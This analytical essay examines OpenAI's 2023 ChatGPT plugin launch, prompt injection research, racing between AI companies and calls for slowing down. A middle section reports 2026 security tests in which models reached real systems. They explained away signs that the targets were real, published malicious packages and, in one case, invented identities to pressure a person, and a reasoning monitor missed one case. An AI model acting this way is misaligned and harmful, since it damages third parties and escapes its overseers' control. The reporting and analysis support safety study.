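Roughly one plugin in eight could harvest data, and one in ten could take over an account on another service. The researchers did not carry out any attacks, and they said that bugs or poor design might explain much of what they saw. One plugin that turned conversations into PDF files received the whole conversation, including a password in the researchers' test. It needed the text to make the PDF, but its privacy policy said that it collected no personal information, and the researchers found no attempt to filter any out.

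Other cases are harder to excuse. One plugin for managing servers prompted users for their passwords or private keys. The store also listed two plugins with the same name and code from different developers, and users could not easily tell which was genuine. The researchers could not determine whether the copy was malicious.

OpenAI thanked them and said the issues posed no security risk to the platform. They replied that users, plugins and the platform were all at risk. At least one developer said it had already reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not fixed it. That developer's account matters more than the totals, because users who saw a plugin in the official store would naturally assume that someone had dealt with such reports.

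Salt Security, a company that tests APIs, later found further flaws that could have let attackers obtain sensitive data and take over accounts on other websites, SecurityWeek reported. One was in how the plugin framework handled logins. A Salt researcher told TechTarget that this flaw had been fixed, but Salt still wanted OpenAI to explain the risks to developers more clearly. Ordinary flaws like these can be fixed with standard methods, but prompt injection so far has no such fix.

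### The same weakness in newer agents

Throughout August 2025, Rehberger published a report a day on prompt injection flaws in AI tools. By the middle of the month, he had covered ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Google's Jules, among others, according to Willison's *The Summer of Johann* (2025). That November, Google listed prompt injection attacks through the browser agent in Antigravity, its new programming tool, as "known issues". Willison noted that Google would therefore pay no reward for reporting them, although it was working on a fix.

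Lists of vulnerable products still don't give the yearly probability that Mowshowitz's bargain depends on. The visible damage has also been smaller than the warnings suggested. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025), Willison was worried by the lack of any headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm. The title, which he took from an essay by Rehberger, refers to organisations getting used to breaking a safety rule when nothing bad follows. This is close to what Mowshowitz meant by "very bad habits". Years without a disaster could mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that too few accounts have been connected so far to make attacks worthwhile.

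The number of connected accounts has since grown. The cryptographer Matthew Green argued, in a passage that Willison quoted on 1 October 2026, that personal agents sharing email, Slack and documents have "exactly the ingredients that a worm needs". A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to the next. Greshake and colleagues had made a small one in their mock email assistant three years earlier.

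### Test environments that were not closed

In the summer of 2026 several companies found that their models had entered real outside systems during security tests. OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. Its models had used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated environment meant to contain them, and had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data.

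Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and described what it found in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It had told its Claude models that they were in a simulation with no internet access and asked them to break into a fictional target, but a misconfiguration had left the machines online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the fictional target's name and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

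Anthropic at first considered these closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values. By September, when it published a fuller assessment and a fourth case, it had concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with stronger hints that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 would take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. The research model had stopped, but this looked like luck, since it continued in most reruns.

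Meta had a similar case. Gold reports in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that a misconfiguration by Irregular, the testing company Meta had hired, put Meta's Muse Spark model online, and the model exploited a flaw in another company's system. Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in a test that Irregular ran in May. Britain's AI Security Institute, by contrast, had given its agents internet access on purpose. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* that one of them invented online identities to pressure a person into approving malicious code. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

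These cases differ a good deal from a consumer plugin. The testers had told the models to attack something and, in Anthropic's and the British tests, had removed safeguards that customers' versions have. Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. No planted text had misled the models, and no user had given them access to an account. With Zapier in 2023, ChatGPT read an email, an act harmless in itself, for someone who had no right to ask. In 2026 the models themselves chose harmful steps to finish a task, which is closer to the kind of problem Mowshowitz probably thought the red team had missed. But they did not pursue goals of their own, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done.

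Anthropic has since isolated its test environments more strictly, set conditions for outside testing partners and added monitors that can block a model while it works. It found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents. Another new monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it treated the targets as simulated on the basis of that reasoning.

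## What did the launch show about OpenAI's commitment to safety and the race between companies?

Mowshowitz concedes that developers could already connect GPT-4 to almost anything, but he thinks the plugin launch still showed outsiders "how much safety is actually being valued" at OpenAI and how much the people involved cared about good habits. Much of his case is the timing, since OpenAI announced the plugins only nine days after it released GPT-4. In *AI #5* he remarked sarcastically that GPT-4 had been out for over a week, "so this was a clear, safe, deliberate pace."

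OpenAI's pace was a little less reckless than the joke suggests. The first plugins almost certainly ran on GPT-3.5, which the public had been using in ChatGPT since November 2022, and OpenAI had been testing GPT-4 since it finished training the model in August 2022. The red team's findings are better evidence for Mowshowitz's criticism. OpenAI knew that plugins could be vulnerable to prompt injection, which nobody could reliably prevent, and released them anyway.

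The post contains very little about competition between companies. The argument about it comes from the post's commenters and from Mowshowitz's weekly round-ups.

### Praise, then doubt

Days before the launch, Mowshowitz had praised OpenAI's safety practices. The company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, a document describing a model's risks and what its developer has done about them. OpenAI reported there that it had let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. ARC ran the model in a loop that let it execute code and delegate work to copies of itself, and found it ineffective at replicating and gathering resources on its own.

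Mowshowitz called the tests neither necessary nor sufficient in *AI #4*, but he was "very pleased" with them because they got OpenAI into the habit of doing such reviews. One commenter on the plugin post went through the same reversal, becoming more optimistic after reading about OpenAI's safety research and then, a week later, finding the plugins "the exact opposite of what I expected".

The launch does not prove that the earlier testing was for show, since a company can be careful about self-copying models but still careless about email. But OpenAI had left that testing unfinished. ARC never had the final version of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune the versions it did have. OpenAI wrote in the system card that ARC would need the final version and the ability to fine-tune it before anyone could reliably judge the released model. The plugin announcement describes red-teaming of the plugins but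 doesn't mention this further testing by ARC.

OpenAI also knew that tools change what a model can do. One red teamer had given GPT-4 a literature search, a molecule search, a web search, a tool for checking whether a chemical was for sale and a planner for making compounds. The model started from a leukemia drug and found similar chemicals for sale, and OpenAI noted that the same method might find substitutes for dangerous compounds. OpenAI concluded that developers should test powerful systems together with the tools and people around them. It red-teamed plugins before the launch, which followed at least part of that recommendation.

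### Jan Leike's plea

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's alignment team, which works on getting models to do what people intend, publicly expressed doubts about rushing to build language models into the whole economy. He asked, "can we pause and think whether it is wise to do so?" He called the technology immature and poorly understood, and warned of "correlated failures", in which many systems go wrong at once because they depend on the same model. In the system card, OpenAI had given the example of several banks that all consult GPT-4 about economic risks and might make the same mistake together.

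Leike had made the plea by 13 April, when Willison (2023) quoted it, and may have made it before the plugin launch. Mowshowitz also mentions Leike just after doubting OpenAI's commitment to safety, joking that he is there for anyone who wants to talk. Mowshowitz may have had this plea in mind, but he does not identify it.

Whatever the plea's exact date, OpenAI's head of alignment was asking the world to hesitate in the same weeks that its product side was recruiting partners. This makes it harder to say what the company as a whole valued.

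### OpenAI's case for learning from use

OpenAI defended the launch as iterative deployment. It wrote that it was releasing plugins gradually to study their "real-world use, impact, and safety and alignment challenges", and that it would have to get all of these right to achieve its mission. It invited outside researchers to apply for access and submit their own evaluations of plugins, and it planned to give more people access as it learned.

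A good argument for the policy is that a small group of testers cannot anticipate what millions of users will do. OpenAI admitted that its red teamers for GPT-4 leaned towards highly educated people with ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that their work was not comprehensive. Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic, went further. In a passage that Willison quoted the day before the launch, Clark wrote that neither OpenAI nor its partners had any idea of the full extent of what GPT-4 could do, and that people would discover it together over the coming years.

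Critics such as the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson drew the opposite conclusion. In *Elon Musk Wants to Pause AI* (2023), she agreed that nobody knows a system's full risks until the public has it, but she thought this made everyone "guinea pigs" and that the risks became more serious once ChatGPT could act on the web.

A company can justify a small release as a way to learn from use, but it can justify a larger one only if it fixes the problems it finds. OpenAI's record on this with plugins is poor. It opened them to all paying subscribers after seven weeks, and it still had no general protection against prompt injection when Johann Rehberger later gave his email demonstration. It seems to have responded more decisively when it found that few people wanted most of the plugins.

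### What OpenAI had written about racing

OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that it was concerned about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards", the spread of bad norms, and faster AI development. It gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before releasing the model. It also recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes to the release would affect the race. They expected less acceleration if OpenAI waited another six months or announced GPT-4 more quietly than it had GPT-3.

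OpenAI replied that a quiet announcement may achieve little when the public can easily use a new ability. It gave no reason there for rejecting the delay. Mowshowitz rewrote the passage as a short comic dialogue in which the forecasters suggest a delay and OpenAI answers, "Yeah, sorry. No," though he appreciated that the company had asked.

Strictly speaking, the plugin launch broke no promise. The forecasters had considered the release of GPT-4 itself, and OpenAI had not committed to a timetable for what came next. The system card cites a promise about racing from OpenAI's charter, but that promise applies to a late stage. If a safety-minded rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), OpenAI would stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

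The launch is much harder to reconcile with the concern behind those passages. OpenAI thought that accessible abilities would speed up rivals even if it announced them quietly, and web access and bookings inside a popular chatbot are abilities of that kind. OpenAI had also already described the harm that Mowshowitz later accused it of causing, since "bad norms" means nearly the same as his "very bad habits".

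### Does one careless company make the others careless?

The commenter who had lost faith in OpenAI wrote that its leaders were ignoring safety "in a way that will force their competitors to ignore it, too." Another commenter wondered whether OpenAI was hurrying because it expected to align its AI better than Google would. If the first superintelligent AI decides everything, a company's caution won't protect anyone unless that company finishes first.

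This commenter therefore wanted developers to favour safety measures that slow them down only a little, such as choosing training data more carefully, setting aside half of any new funding for safety research, and giving users easy ways to report bad behaviour. The commenter preferred these to halting progress until someone solves problems that nobody yet knows how to approach. But every company can tell itself that it is the responsible one, and if they all do, they will all hurry to develop their models.

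The companies were already hurrying when OpenAI launched plugins. Google announced AI features for Gmail, Docs and its other office products on the day GPT-4 came out, and Microsoft followed two days later. Neither company had released its features yet, though Microsoft was testing its version with 20 corporate customers. Mowshowitz expected these products to lock in customers, because an assistant is most useful when it already has a person's emails and documents. He called the contest "super high stakes, winner take all". By that reasoning, OpenAI needed plugins to reach the same data because it had no email service or office suite.

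Google opened the waiting list for its chatbot Bard on 21 March, two days before the plugin launch. Mowshowitz found Bard fun but much less capable than GPT-3.5. He thought Google had launched without enough data on how people would use it, and had chosen a small model to serve many people and collect that data quickly. Bard already had current information and used a calculator automatically, so Google had connected a model to simple tools before it could have reacted to OpenAI's plugins.

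Google did not let Bard read users' Gmail and Docs until September 2023, and Anthropic did not make tool use generally available to Claude's developers until May 2024. If plugins put pressure on competitors, they were slow to respond. They probably would have built these connections anyway, since customers wanted them. OpenAI said that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out.

### Is it better for weak models to fail in public?

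One commenter disliked the commercial rush. But if companies were going to build these systems regardless, the commenter preferred that the systems be "terribly broken" now, while the stakes were low, so that the public would learn how hard modern AI is to steer. Mowshowitz later said something similar about Auto-GPT.

Someone replied that OpenAI already knew as much as the public was likely to learn, and was pressing on. Public failures might even make people underestimate the danger. If AI brought only more privacy breaches, ransomware and manipulation, people would treat these as a worse version of familiar annoyances. Another commenter said that humanity had learned not to use weapons like nuclear bombs, which left its judgement intact, but had become addicted to weapons like propaganda and advertising, which damage the judgement people need to learn from them. This commenter expected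 language models to fall into the second group. Others asked how long the stakes would stay low.

Later events mostly support the pessimists' view. Prompt injection was publicly known before the plugin launch, and companies have responded by patching individual products and connecting more accounts. Some people did learn from the failures, such as the security researchers who now look for these flaws, but they are far fewer than the public the first commenter hoped to reach.

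### Had safety researchers given up on keeping AI offline?

A different commenter blamed the safety researchers. For years people had proposed keeping a dangerous AI "in a box", cut off from the outside world. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, argued that a sufficiently intelligent AI would get out. The commenter thought he was right, but believed that developers had then concluded that boxes weren't worth the trouble. If researchers had pushed hard for boxes, the commenter argued, Bing's chatbot and plugins might have come a year or two later, or never. The commenter found it strange to complain about the lack of boxes when nobody had demanded them.

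Another person claimed to have proposed such a plan a year earlier. Developers would train an AI on data without information about humans or computers, keep it in a sandbox, and sell harmless products such as games and artificial landscapes. Safety researchers had objected that the plan would fail against a vastly superhuman AI. Someone asked whether an AI could infer from the remaining data that humans existed. Others answered that even imperfect containment could give developers more time and some warning.

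A more practical weakness of the plan, as one of its supporters admitted, is that companies would probably resist it because they want capable products. A model with no knowledge of people or computers cannot book a flight. However, OpenAI kept its code interpreter offline, even though this made it less useful. Companies will evidently isolate a tool to guard against a specific, familiar danger such as running untested code. If researchers had argued for similarly narrow limits, they might have won a few more, though it is hard to believe they could have kept chatbots off the web altogether.

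### The pause letter

In the week after the launch, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race". *FLI open letter* on LessWrong lists the signatories, who included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell as well as Elon Musk.

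Casey Newton discussed the letter and the plugin launch together in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. He had asked OpenAI about fears that plugins would enable new kinds of harm, and the company had not replied. He found flaws in the letter, including signatures from people who had not signed, but it persuaded him that the industry was moving faster than society could absorb. He also noted cuts that OpenAI's plugins cannot have caused: the Financial Times had reported that Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter had all recently reduced their responsible AI teams.

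A pause in training would not have stopped plugins, because they gave new access to models that already existed. Olson recognized this immediately, arguing that it hardly mattered whether OpenAI agreed to the letter's proposed pause if companies were already rushing to build ChatGPT into their systems. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post had refused to sign the letter for another reason, fearing that the most responsible companies would be most likely to keep to a pause and would then lose the race.

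No laboratory paused. Six months later, Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected it to stop them. He said a "race to the bottom" had kept executives from halting their work.

### Leike's departure and the calls of 2026

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a project to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike went on the 80,000 Hours podcast to discuss the project and recruit staff. OpenAI probably wouldn't have done this if it didn't care about safety at all.

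Leike resigned in May 2024, days after OpenAI launched GPT-4o, and then joined Anthropic. He said that safety had taken second place to "shiny products", as Milmo (2024) reported in *OpenAI putting 'shiny products' above safety, says departing researcher*. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. His account supports Mowshowitz's inference better than the plugin launch does, because he had seen over several years how OpenAI divided its resources. However, he was describing the company as a whole and did not single out plugins.

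By 2026 people inside several companies were asking for help to slow down. In July more than 1,100 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he proposed laws that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would use the rules to protect themselves.

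If the employees are sincere, people who value safety can still work for companies that move too fast, and competition explains some of the haste that Mowshowitz attributed to values. Competition explains less of the plugin launch, because OpenAI was well ahead of Google in March 2023, judging by Mowshowitz's account of Bard, and could have left Zapier out of the first group of partners without losing that lead.
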